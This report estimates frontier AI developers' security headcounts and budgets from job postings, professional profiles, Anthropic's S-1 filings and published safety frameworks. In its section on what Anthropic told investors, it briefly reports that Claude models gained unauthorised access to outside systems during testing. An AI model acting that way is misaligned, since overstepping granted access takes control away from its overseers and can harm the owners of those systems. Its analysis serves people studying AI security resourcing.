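In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to gain time to improve the security around the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading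 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no incident had prompted it.

The delay may well have cost Anthropic more than a year of security salaries, though nobody outside the company can check. Amodei gave two purposes for the six weeks, as he did for the 150 engineers, and did not say how either figure was divided between them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That would increase the number of safety staff, but not necessarily the number of security staff.

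### Staff totals and the other developers

To turn a share into a number of people, we need the company's total staff on the same date, because these companies grow fast. Suppose a firm had 500 employees when it reported a security share of 8%, and has 5,000 now. The reported share amounted to 40 people. Multiplying it by the current total gives 400, but that assumes security hiring has kept pace with the rest of the company, which is usually what we want to find out.

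Anthropic published both percentages without totals, and Olson's total of more than 11,000 people can't be used instead because it covers four companies together. Kolter's count of safety staff at OpenAI is also not comparable to Anthropic's 8%.

Applying Anthropic's 5–10% to other developers may not be a reliable way to fill such gaps. It gives at least a reasonable first guess for OpenAI, which is also built around AI models. But that guess assumes that OpenAI wants to stop the same attackers and has a similar mix of researchers, engineers and sales staff.

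The method works badly for Google DeepMind because Google's own security staff, who would not be counted as DeepMind employees, protect much of the infrastructure that its AI researchers use. Taking 5–10% of DeepMind's staff would therefore miss many of the people who protect its models, while taking 5–10% of Alphabet's would include people who protect email, advertising and phones. The same problem applies to Meta and Microsoft, which also develop models inside much larger businesses.

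Mistral and xAI are closer to Anthropic in structure, but a small staff would be a problem for either. Five per cent of 300 employees is 15 people, and a round-the-clock watch would occupy about five of them, leaving about ten for code review and all other security work. A small developer that wants ASL-3 protection would probably need to assign a larger share of its staff to security than Anthropic expected to, or buy more of the work from outside.

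## What can job postings and professional profiles tell us about team size?

Few developers have published the share of their staff who work on security, as Anthropic has. But most advertise their jobs, and many of their employees have public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, so outsiders can count both. Job postings show where a company wants to hire. Profiles are a closer guide to who works there, but calculating a headcount from them requires two estimates that can easily change the result by a factor of nearly two.

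### Counting security openings

A good first step is to save a dated copy of the company's whole careers page, because the listings change every week. On 24 October 2026, OpenAI advertised 795 jobs, each with a team label. Thirty were labelled "Security" and two "Corporate Security", a team that was hiring for staff vetting and for government work with special security rules. Together, these 32 security openings made up 4.0% of the total.

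The next step is to remove duplicates by city, which is difficult. OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* is one listing that covers New York, Seattle, San Francisco and remote work, but it had three separate listings for application security engineers and two for network engineers. Merging identical titles reduces the 30 Security listings to 26. That may remove too many, since a network engineer in London and another in San Francisco are probably two hires. If only the security listings are merged, security's share will come out too low, because other listings are duplicated too. One job helping customers with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, appeared eight times.

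The next step is to sort the roles by whichever definition of security staff the count is meant to use. Searching the titles for a keyword works badly. On the October page, 28 titles contained "security", but only 17 of them were among the 32. The search missed half of the Security team's listings, including its network engineers, privacy engineers and threat investigator. It also picked up seven jobs in areas such as national security sales and cybersecurity products. The total came close to 32 only because these two errors nearly cancelled out. A search for "cyber" does even worse, finding 17 jobs, none of them in the Security team and several of which involve selling to customers or helping them use OpenAI's models.

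The company's own labels are better, though they follow its organisation chart. OpenAI's Security listings included five for privacy engineers, two of whom would work on "lawful access", which presumably means legal demands for users' data. Anthropic labels its *Security Development Project Specialist*, who plans security for new offices, as "Security". Labels also leave out some security jobs, including four that the keyword search found for security engineers in OpenAI's hardware and consumer-device teams. These four belong in the engineering count, which would rise to at least 36, or 4.5%.

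The final step is to repeat the count later using the same rules. Twelve days earlier, on 12 October, OpenAI had advertised 811 jobs, of which 26 were in Security and three in Corporate Security, or 3.6%. The increase to 4.0% is weak evidence of a shift towards security, because it comes from a net gain of three listings and a slightly smaller total. Two of the five new Security listings were the lawful-access jobs. In the same twelve days, a job dealing with harmful cyber use of OpenAI's models moved from the Trust & Safety label to Support Delivery, apparently without any change in the work. The total also varies, and was 781 on 7 September. It would take several months of counts to establish a trend.

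The same method takes a little more effort for Anthropic because its job listings have no department labels. Anthropic's *Join our team* had about 435 listings on 23 April 2026, with each department's jobs grouped together. The security group had 24 jobs, and two security programme manager jobs appeared elsewhere, for a total of 26, or 6.0% of all listings.

On this evidence, Anthropic's and OpenAI's hiring priorities for security are hard to tell apart. Security's share of job openings was about half again as high at Anthropic, but Anthropic's security group included three IT jobs, while OpenAI listed ten IT jobs under a separate label. That label supports the earlier guess that OpenAI's IT staff sit outside its security department. Adding those ten jobs gives OpenAI 42 openings, or 5.3% of its total. The remaining gap amounts to about three jobs at Anthropic, and the two pages are six months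 apart.

Job boards that copy these pages add further error because each applies its own filter. Fast AI Jobs' *Anthropic Security Engineer Jobs* listed five openings on 11 June 2026. About a month earlier, *Anthropic Jobs* on cyberjobs.ai listed 23, including one for an engineer to build cybersecurity products. Anyone who read the two counts as a trend would think Anthropic had nearly stopped hiring security staff. Fast AI Jobs' *OpenAI · Security Engineer* listed nine openings in June, less than a third of the number under the company's own labels in October.

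| Date in 2026 | Company | How the roles were chosen | Security openings | Share of all openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Anthropic | Security group on its own page, plus two programme managers | 26 | 6.0% |
| May | Anthropic | Loose filter on cyberjobs.ai | 23 | Unknown |
| 11 June | Anthropic | Job-title filter at Fast AI Jobs | 5 | Unknown |
| June | OpenAI | Job-title filter at Fast AI Jobs | 9 | Unknown |
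| 12 October | OpenAI | Its own team labels | 29 | 3.6% |
| 24 October | OpenAI | Its own team labels | 32 | 4.0% |

### Epoch AI's study and an earlier newsletter count

Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used career pages to examine the leading developers' strategies in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study in Epoch AI's newsletter. They collected the roles open in early March 2026 at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and sorted them by function. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they also compared some functions' shares of open roles with those of a year earlier.

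| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 31%, up from 17% | 28%, up from 18% |
| Part of those: technical roles helping customers adopt AI | 11%, up from 5% | 17%, up from 11% |
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Custom chips | None | 3% |

The study doesn't give a share for security. Subtracting sales and research leaves 57% of Anthropic's openings and 65% of OpenAI's, but that remainder also includes product engineering, finance, law and everything else, so it is far too high an upper limit for security to be useful. The method could have isolated security, because OpenAI's 3% share for chips came from only 21 listings, fewer than its Security team had in October. Denain and Hutcheson were asking about products, customers and computing instead.

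For xAI and DeepMind they reported only particular groups of jobs: 27 openings at xAI for people who produce training data, and nine at DeepMind in robotics. They also warned that DeepMind's page is a poor guide to its sales effort, because Google's sales organisation sells its models. A count of DeepMind's security openings would have the same problem.

The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* similarly sorted job listings from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but questioned most of the findings. It classified about 40% of the listings at both Anthropic and OpenAI as sales, well above Epoch's figures. The counts may come from different months, but different categories probably also explain part of the gap, since the newsletter explicitly included marketing and partnerships in sales.

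The newsletter's categories are a bigger problem for security, because it combined AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering. Grouping the listings on OpenAI's page of 24 October the same way would add 19 from its safety and alignment teams and ten from Trust & Safety to the security count. The total would be 61, or 7.7%, nearly double the share for security alone. The newsletter reports that OpenAI's openings in this category were for traditional security rather than AI safety, but gives no number for them.

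### Why openings are a poor guide to staff

Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A single listing could also lead to one hire, ten or none.

Security's share of openings matches its share of staff only if security is hiring at the same rate as the rest of the company and its jobs take equally long to fill. Suppose the invented firm, with 150 core security staff among 5,000 employees (3%), wants to expand that team by half and everything else by a fifth. It will advertise 75 security jobs and 970 others, so security will make up 7.2% of its openings. Multiplying 7.2% by 5,000 gives 360 security staff, more than twice the real number. For a company that built up its security team early and is now hiring mostly salespeople, the same method would give too low a number.

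The number of openings depends on how long jobs stay open as well as on how fast a team is growing. It is roughly the number of jobs opened each month multiplied by the months each stays open. If OpenAI always has about 30 Security listings, and each stays up for three months and leads to one hire, the company hires about 120 people a year for these jobs. If each stays up for a year, it hires about 30. Security jobs may well take longer to fill than sales jobs, since few people have experience of protecting clusters of specialised chips. In that case, security would be overrepresented among the openings.

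Some listings stay up for a long time. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) first appeared on 22 January 2025 and was still live 19 months later, on 21 August 2026. Anthropic may have been hiring steadily through it, or it may have struggled to find anyone. Fast AI Jobs listed a job with the same title as posted on 26 May 2026, so its readers would have thought the opening was new. By contrast, Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) first appeared on 20 August 2026.

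A listing that disappears is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* was open in June 2026 but absent from both October pages. OpenAI may have filled the job, dropped it, or merged it into its general listing for detection and response.

Postings also miss people who change jobs within the company. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which required no job postings. The 26 security openings on its careers page that April are therefore a poor guide to how many people were doing security work at the time.

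Job postings show fairly well what kind of work a company intends to staff. In April, Anthropic was looking for someone to lead physical security at its North American data centres, which fits its plans to build more of its own. It was also looking for an incident manager and a manager of detection engineers in Zürich, probably to cover the hours when its American staff are asleep. The postings don't give the size of either team.

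### Estimating a team from professional profiles

Profiles measure people rather than vacancies. The estimate takes three numbers:

N = M × p ÷ c

The number of security staff can be estimated as N = M × p / c, where M is the number of profiles that a search matches, p is the share of those matches who work in security at the company, and c is the share of the company's security staff whom the search can find. Multiplying by p removes the false matches, and dividing by c adds back the people the search missed.

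Suppose a search finds 200 profiles, p is between 0.7 and 0.9, and c is between 0.6 and 0.85. The lowest estimate of team size is 200 × 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 165. The highest is 200 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 300. These numbers are invented, but an error this large is realistic even when the profile count is undisputed.

A researcher can estimate p by reading 50 of the matched profiles, chosen at random, and deciding whether each person fits the definition. If 40 do, p is about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 0.9. Reading all 200 would remove the sampling error, but some profiles would still be hard to classify.

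Estimating c is harder, because it concerns people who aren't in the results. One approach is to collect names from another source, such as conference programmes or the company's technical papers, and check how many of them the search found. If it found 30 out of 40, c is about 0.75, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. But conference speakers are probably more likely than their colleagues to keep a public profile. If so, the test will overestimate c, and the headcount will come out too low.

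Security staff have more reason than most employees to keep their work private. A list of the people who control access to model weights would help anyone planning to deceive, bribe or threaten them. Insider-threat investigators may not want colleagues to know what they do. One of OpenAI's Corporate Security listings includes the abbreviations CSSO and CPSO, which are titles for contractors' security officers on classified American government programmes. Someone in that job may not be free to describe it in public.

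Vague titles reduce c further. Half of OpenAI's Security listings in October didn't have "security" in the title. If its staff use their advertised titles online, a search for that word would find only about half of them, even if everyone had a complete, public profile. Setting c at 0.5 in the example gives 280 to 360 people, which is mostly above the original range. Collecting every profile that names the company and reading the job descriptions would find more of the staff, but it takes far longer and still misses anyone who writes only "Member of Technical Staff".

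Stale profiles raise the estimate, because people who leave don't always update them. If 20 of the 200 matches have left and the check doesn't catch them, the estimate will be about 11% too high. Recent hires who haven't yet added the new job lower it. At a fast-growing company, these hires may outnumber the leavers with stale profiles, but an outsider has no good way of knowing.

The method doesn't work for DeepMind, because many of the Google staff who protect its models presumably don't mention DeepMind in their profiles. Suppose a search correctly identified 20 DeepMind security staff. The total would be 40 if they were half of the people doing the work, but 400 if they were a twentieth. The formula can at best estimate how many security staff identify themselves with the laboratory, which is less useful than knowing how many protect its models.

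For independent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a careful profile count is probably the best way for an outsider to estimate the size of the core security team. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should include M, p, c and the search terms, so that others can see how it changes under different assumptions.

### A figure with no source: "30 to 50 security engineers"

*AI Security Engineer at OpenAI*, a page on a careers website, gives a "Team Size Estimate" of "30 to 50 security engineers". The page has no named author or date, and it doesn't say whether the number came from profiles, an employee or a guess. Without a method, we can't tell what uncertainty the range is meant to cover.

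The page's team-size figure can't be checked directly, but some of the facts around it can. The page presents GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as one of the company's frontier systems, and it gives ChatGPT "over 100 million" weekly users. Both claims were years out of date by 2026, yet the page quotes a market size for that year, so somebody wrote or revised it recently without correcting the older material. The team size could be equally old. Much of the remaining text is general career advice that would fit almost any AI company, so it is less likely that anyone researched OpenAI's staffing for the page.

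The definition is also unclear. According to the page, these engineers protect model weights but also build detection systems for harmful content and test new models before release. Some of this work is misuse prevention, which belongs only in the all-in count. "Engineers" may also leave out compliance staff, programme managers and guards.

OpenAI's job listings offer a rough check on the page's estimate of 30 to 50 security engineers. Six of the 30 Security openings on 24 October were for programme managers. The other 24 would equal about half of a team of 50, or four-fifths of a team of 30. A fast-growing company might try to expand that quickly, so the listings don't disprove the estimate. But they cover application security, infrastructure, AI agents, intrusion detection, networks, suppliers and privacy, among other areas, and 30 to 50 engineers would be spread thinly across them, so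 the team is probably larger. The estimate deserves no weight in either direction, and it shouldn't serve as the low end of a range merely because it is the only published number.

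## What do securities filings and pay data reveal about spending?

To estimate security spending from headcount, we need to know what each person costs and what else the company buys for security. Securities filings and advertised salaries help with both. The most useful filing so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted to the SEC on 26 October, before the company first sold shares to the public. An S-1 describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential investors. Anthropic's does not list security separately among its main expenses, but the other figures help show how large security spending could be and where it would appear in the accounts.

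### Where security costs sit in Anthropic's accounts

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Anthropic once expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security, which would be 265 to 530 people at that size. This range is not an estimate of its current security team, because the company may have hired faster in sales than in security since then.

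*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists Anthropic's main operating expenses for the first half of 2026. Operating expenses totaled about $17 billion, and subtracting the three named lines leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else.

| Expense line | First half of 2026 | Security costs it probably includes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Computing used for monitoring; guards and locks that data centre owners include in the rent |
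| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | Little, apart from answering customers' questions about security |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | Pay of the security department and of engineers doing security-adjacent work |
| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | Audits, software licences, contractors |

The last column is a guess based on how companies usually keep their books. If it is roughly right, security costs are spread over at least three lines, and nobody outside the company can separate them out.

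Security's share of staff is also a poor guide to its share of spending. If 8% of Anthropic's staff still worked on security, as in 2024, and cost as much as their average colleague, their pay would have been about $250 million for the half-year. That would be 8% of personnel costs but 1.5% of operating expenses, because Anthropic spends nearly three times as much on computing as on people.

For the same reason, it would be a mistake to judge an AI developer's security budget as a share of its IT spending, as people often do for other companies. Ten per cent of Anthropic's computing costs would be about $1.8 billion a year, enough to employ about 1,500 people at $1.2 million each, or more than a quarter of the company's staff.

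Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with third-quarter results, a week after the first filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, while revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Operating expenses must therefore have risen from about $10.6 billion to about $17.5 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

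The totals swing so much that outsiders could not see even a doubling of the security budget in them. An extra $100 million for security would have been 1.4% of the quarter's increase. A security budget of $500 million a year would be about 0.7% of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic could plausibly treat it as immaterial to investors.

Anthropic's capital spending sets a firm upper limit on what it spent on security hardware that it bought outright and recorded as a long-term asset, such as tamper-resistant devices for storing encryption keys. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts total capital spending at only $482 million in the first half of the year. The limit leaves out leased equipment, and it won't be useful for long. Anthropic has started to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and chips and other equipment make up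 about 80% of a data centre's cost, so security hardware will soon be a small part of a much larger total.

### What Anthropic told investors about security

Nolan reports that Anthropic's list of risk factors runs to about 94 pages. It includes the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, also finds cyber threats among the risks related to China. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits over undisclosed risks. The length therefore reflects legal caution and is not evidence of a large security team.

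*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, which means querying a model an immense number of times to train another one on its answers. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without stealing the weights. The staff who catch such customers belong in the all-in count. Their work is unusual in that each account they close reduces sales.

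The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic in October on subjects including data protection and product security, according to Franzen. Anthropic's answers might well describe how it staffs this work. But the agency normally keeps such investigations confidential, so the public may never see the answers.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Lotz (2026) published *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As a listed company, Anthropic now comes under Item 106, so its first annual report, which should appear in 2027, will have to describe how it manages cybersecurity risks, but it won't have to give a security headcount or budget.

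### Filings by other developers

OpenAI has no public filing to compare with Anthropic's. It had confidentially filed a draft S-1 by June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027. The public version will probably give a staff total and broad expense lines, as Anthropic's does. Those figures would at least show whether the two companies spend similar amounts per employee.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. Its filings are a poor source for xAI's security spending because the group also builds rockets and runs satellites, which need protection from spies and saboteurs too. Even with an exact figure for the whole group, readers would learn little about who guards xAI's models.

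Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have the same problem on a larger scale. Their income statements divide costs by function, into cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general and administrative expenses. They have no line for security, and each category mixes AI with much older businesses. The salary of an engineer who protects Google's model weights probably falls under research and development, along with the salaries of people who work on maps and phones.

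Sometimes one company's filing reveals another's costs. Fried reports that Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at the time of SpaceX's filing, and that payments reach $3.1 billion a month in Anthropic's own, more recent filing. Security suppliers' filings are unlikely to reveal what AI developers spend, because one developer would rarely be a large enough customer for a supplier to mention, and the contract might be secret. Part of what Anthropic pays SpaceX presumably covers guards and access controls at SpaceX's data centres, so this security spending appears in Anthropic's accounts as computing.

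### Estimating spending from below

Since no filing gives the total, the alternative is to add up the parts:

S = F × L + T + A + H + C

S is yearly security spending. F is the number of full-time-equivalent security staff, and L is the loaded cost of each. T covers security software and contractors, A covers audits and outside testing, H is the yearly cost of secure hardware, and C is the computing used for monitoring.

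Job advertisements are the best public starting point for L. OpenAI advertised base pay of $266,000 to $385,000 for an engineer to detect insider threats. It wanted mid-level or senior candidates with at least five years' experience, so the range is too high for some jobs in the department and too low for its managers. The range also excludes equity, bonuses and benefits such as medical insurance, a pension contribution, daily meals and up to 24 weeks of parental leave. Assuming benefits, payroll taxes and overheads add 30% to base pay, the engineer would cost about $350,000 to $500,000 before equity and bonuses.

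Anthropic's accounts provide a rough upper limit on the cost of a security engineer. Personnel costs of $3.15 billion for six months, doubled and divided by 5,300 employees, come to about $1.2 million per person per year. The true company-wide average was probably higher, because Anthropic presumably had fewer employees in the spring than in September, and higher still if it counts its salespeople's pay under sales and marketing rather than personnel costs. But the average includes some very highly paid AI researchers, so a typical security engineer may cost much less.

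Much of the gap between $350,000 and $1.2 million is probably equity. Anthropic also reports an operating result that excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, which is $2.3 billion better than its standard result for the first half of 2026. If all of that were stock-based pay within personnel costs, the remaining cash cost would be about $320,000 per employee per year. Some of the $2.3 billion was charitable gifts, so the actual cash cost was higher, but the calculation puts it near OpenAI's advertised salaries.

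The invented firm's total depends on which of these figures is used. The low case counts its core team of 150 people and excludes equity. The high case uses the 350 full-time equivalents in its engineering count and the $1.2 million average. Non-staff amounts are assumptions because no developer publishes them.

| Cost | Low case | High case | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $52 million | $420 million | 150 people at $350,000; 350 at $1.2 million |
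| Software and contractors | $10 million | $50 million | $2,000 or $10,000 for each of 5,000 employees |
| Audits and outside testing | $2 million | $10 million | A few outside firms, or many |
| Secure hardware | $5 million | $50 million | Purchase price spread over the years of use |
| Computing for monitoring | $10 million | $100 million | 0.1% or 1% of a $10 billion computing bill |
| Total | $79 million | $630 million | |

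The high total is eight times the low one for the same firm. Most of the gap comes from staff costs, because the loaded cost per person varies by a factor of 3.4 and the number of people counted as security staff varies by a factor of 2.3, depending on the definition. Better information about audit fees would therefore hardly narrow the range.

Computing for monitoring is the security cost most likely to grow. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully, which is $22.4 billion a year at that rate. If Anthropic used 1% of that to have AI models read security records and watch other AI agents, the cost would be $224 million a year, more than the $180 million that 150 security staff would cost at $1.2 million each. At 0.1%, it would be about $22 million, and outsiders have no good evidence for either percentage.

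To avoid double counting, contractors belong under T, not F, and the salaries of engineers who build security hardware belong in F × L, not H. Fines and legal claims after a breach should be excluded because they are costs of failing to protect something, and including them would make a breach look like increased investment in security.

### Why equity makes the loaded cost hard to fix

OpenAI's advertisement offers equity without stating an amount, and even the exact number of shares would not show what the equity costs the company. Under US accounting rules, a company generally values shares given to employees at the date of the grant and spreads that cost over the years in which the employee earns them. That cost can be very different from what the shares turn out to be worth.

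If a hypothetical engineer received 10,000 shares worth $20 each, to be earned over four years, the company would record a cost of $50,000 a year. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, estimated an offering price of $70 to $78 a share. At those prices, the 2,500 shares the engineer earns each year would be worth $175,000 to $195,000. If a colleague joined in the same job in November with the same number of shares, the company would record that higher amount as the colleague's yearly share cost. Two people in the same job can therefore have very different loaded costs because one joined earlier.

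Private companies often grant shares that employees receive only if the company lists, and the accounts may then show several years of cost in the quarter of the listing. If Anthropic's grants work this way, its personnel costs for the last quarter of 2026 will jump even if it hires no one. Dividing that quarter's costs by the number of employees would then greatly overstate the loaded cost per employee.

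Cash cost is better for estimating how much money a developer has to find each year, and the full cost including equity is better for estimating what shareholders give up. Full-time equivalents are safer for comparing effort between companies, because a rise in the share price can double the dollar cost of a security team that does the same work.

A lack of cash is unlikely to limit security at Anthropic. According to Tully, the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing. Its revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee, so even a security engineer who costs $1.2 million would cost less than a fifth of that. People with the right experience are probably scarcer than cash, as is the time of everyone whose work the new controls slow down.

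### What does a six-week delay cost?

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and Lotz reports that the company would postpone it further if necessary. A security budget would not show what Anthropic lost through this delay or by postponing product features in the spring.

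Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which used its model of AI progress and thinks the result is a slight underestimate.

The number is probably small because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic can keep testing better training methods and use them when the run begins, so the January model should be somewhat better than the November one would have been. Lifland contrasts this one-time delay with another of Anthropic's steps, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research,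 then in the group's model full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Amodei had good reason to stress the sacrifice, because he was presenting the delay as a voluntary first step in an essay that asks for legislation. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks many years of slowdown are needed, so six weeks was bound to look small to it. The project's figure also depends on a model of future progress that nobody can yet check.

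But the two claims are compatible. Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position against its competitors, and Lifland about when dangerous AI arrives in the world. A delay could lose Anthropic a lot of business while hardly changing that date, especially if its competitors carry on. The figure of two to three days therefore doesn't measure the commercial effect, which is what matters for estimating what Anthropic gives up for security.

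The company's growth gives a rough upper figure for the commercial cost. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If all growth at that pace depended on new models and started six weeks late, quarterly revenue would be about $2.5 billion lower until the company caught up. This figure is too high because existing models also win customers. If a tenth of the growth depended on the new model, the loss would be about $250 million a quarter, which is still more than the invented firm's annual security budget in the low case.

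There is some evidence that customers respond to small differences between models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. A competitor that releases a better model during the extra six weeks could take business from Anthropic.

Some savings offset the loss, because the chips Anthropic had set aside for pretraining could serve customers or run other research in the meantime. The company has at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would sell it, and the short-term capacity it rented in the third quarter cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. If the freed chips replaced some of that short-term capacity, the delay may have reduced spending for a few weeks. The savings depend on whether the chips were already installed and suited to serving customers, which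 Anthropic hasn't said.

The delay is also evidence of how willing Anthropic is to bear such costs. Mowshowitz read the S-1 a month before the announcement and concluded that the company was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and that it would not slow the frontier on its own. The prediction that it would not slow down alone now looks too strong, since Anthropic delayed a major training run without waiting for its competitors. But the filing, whose readers were deciding whether to buy shares, may still have downplayed the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he did not say how much.

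In May, Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks within one or two years, so the six-week delay is far too short for that. It is long enough to remove access to the weights from people and programs that don't need it, which costs little and could stop a theft.

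## What do safety frameworks and AI laws reveal about resources?

A company that keeps its security budget private may still publish the level of protection it is aiming for, and outsiders can try to estimate the resources that would require. These targets usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first such framework. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that require the largest developers to write such policies and publish at least part of them.

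### From a promise to a number of staff

We can estimate how many security staff a company needs by starting with the attacker it promises to stop. We then list the controls that would stop that attacker, estimate the hours it takes to run them, and convert the hours into full-time equivalents.

Anthropic has published enough to try this for its ASL-3 standard. Its page of policy updates (2026) includes 17 kinds of security control that it planned in October 2024. Some can run mostly on software, such as blocking unapproved programs on employees' laptops. Others need people: the security team to review changes to infrastructure, staff to monitor access to the model weights by hand, and somebody to sweep offices for listening devices.

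If the invented firm of 5,000 employees makes 400 infrastructure changes a week and a security engineer needs 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews take 100 hours a week, or 2.5 full-time equivalents. At 2,000 changes a week, they take 12.5. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it uses automated review for changes to its infrastructure code. If people reviewed only one in 20 of the 2,000 changes and software handled the rest, the firm would need about 0.6 full-time equivalents. The estimate for this control, one of 17, therefore ranges from less than one person to more than twelve.

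The promise can also be unclear. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in early 2026, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required that even skilled technical employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky thinks the broader goal was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, and that the company probably met the narrower one even without one of the main controls it built for the standard. Since people inside the company disagreed about what the promise meant, an outsider can't estimate a headcount from it with much confidence.

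Companies also fail to do what they have promised. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in one of the main safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The gap affected protection against misuse, and nobody took any weights. But security controls could have similar gaps, even when a policy features them prominently.

### What seven developers promise

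METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that every framework except that of the Korean company Naver covers the security of model weights.

The table gives Anthropic's terms as of July 2026 and those of six other developers as of December 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so some of the older terms may have changed.

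| Developer | Attacker to be stopped | Trigger | Any word on resources | What it would halt without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, but not states that single it out | Models that could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons; already reached | An officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | No general promise since February 2026 |
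| OpenAI | None named | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No amount | Deployment and development |
| Google DeepMind | RAND SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | No amount | Deployment and development |
| Meta | None named | High or critical risk from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons | At critical risk, protection as far as is commercially practicable | Deployment and development |
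| xAI | Motivated attackers other than states | None; xAI describes this protection as already in place | No amount | Deployment |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | High or critical risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | More investment needed before it could secure critical-risk models | Deployment and development |
| Amazon | None named | "Critical capability thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | No amount | Deployment |

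None of the seven gives a number of security staff or a budget. Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to translate into effort because it uses RAND's scale, but it ranges from defending against professional hackers at SL2 to defending against leading state agencies at SL4. To estimate what DeepMind needs today, we would have to know which of its capability levels its models have reached.

We can't estimate Meta's security spending from the protection it promises, because it promises as much as is commercially practicable, which depends on how much it is willing to spend.

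A pause could cost far more than a security department, so a company that expects to keep a promise to halt has good reason to hire security staff well before its models reach the threshold. Amazon and xAI have a weaker reason because they promised only to hold back deployment and could continue training the model while they caught up.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these companies keeps its promises. METR found accountability provisions in all 12 frameworks, but it counts internal oversight as well as external. OpenAI includes outside audits among its security controls. An outside party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but under its current policy the review covers procedure, not results. A company could pass such a review by publishing its reports on time, even if its security team was too small.

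Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

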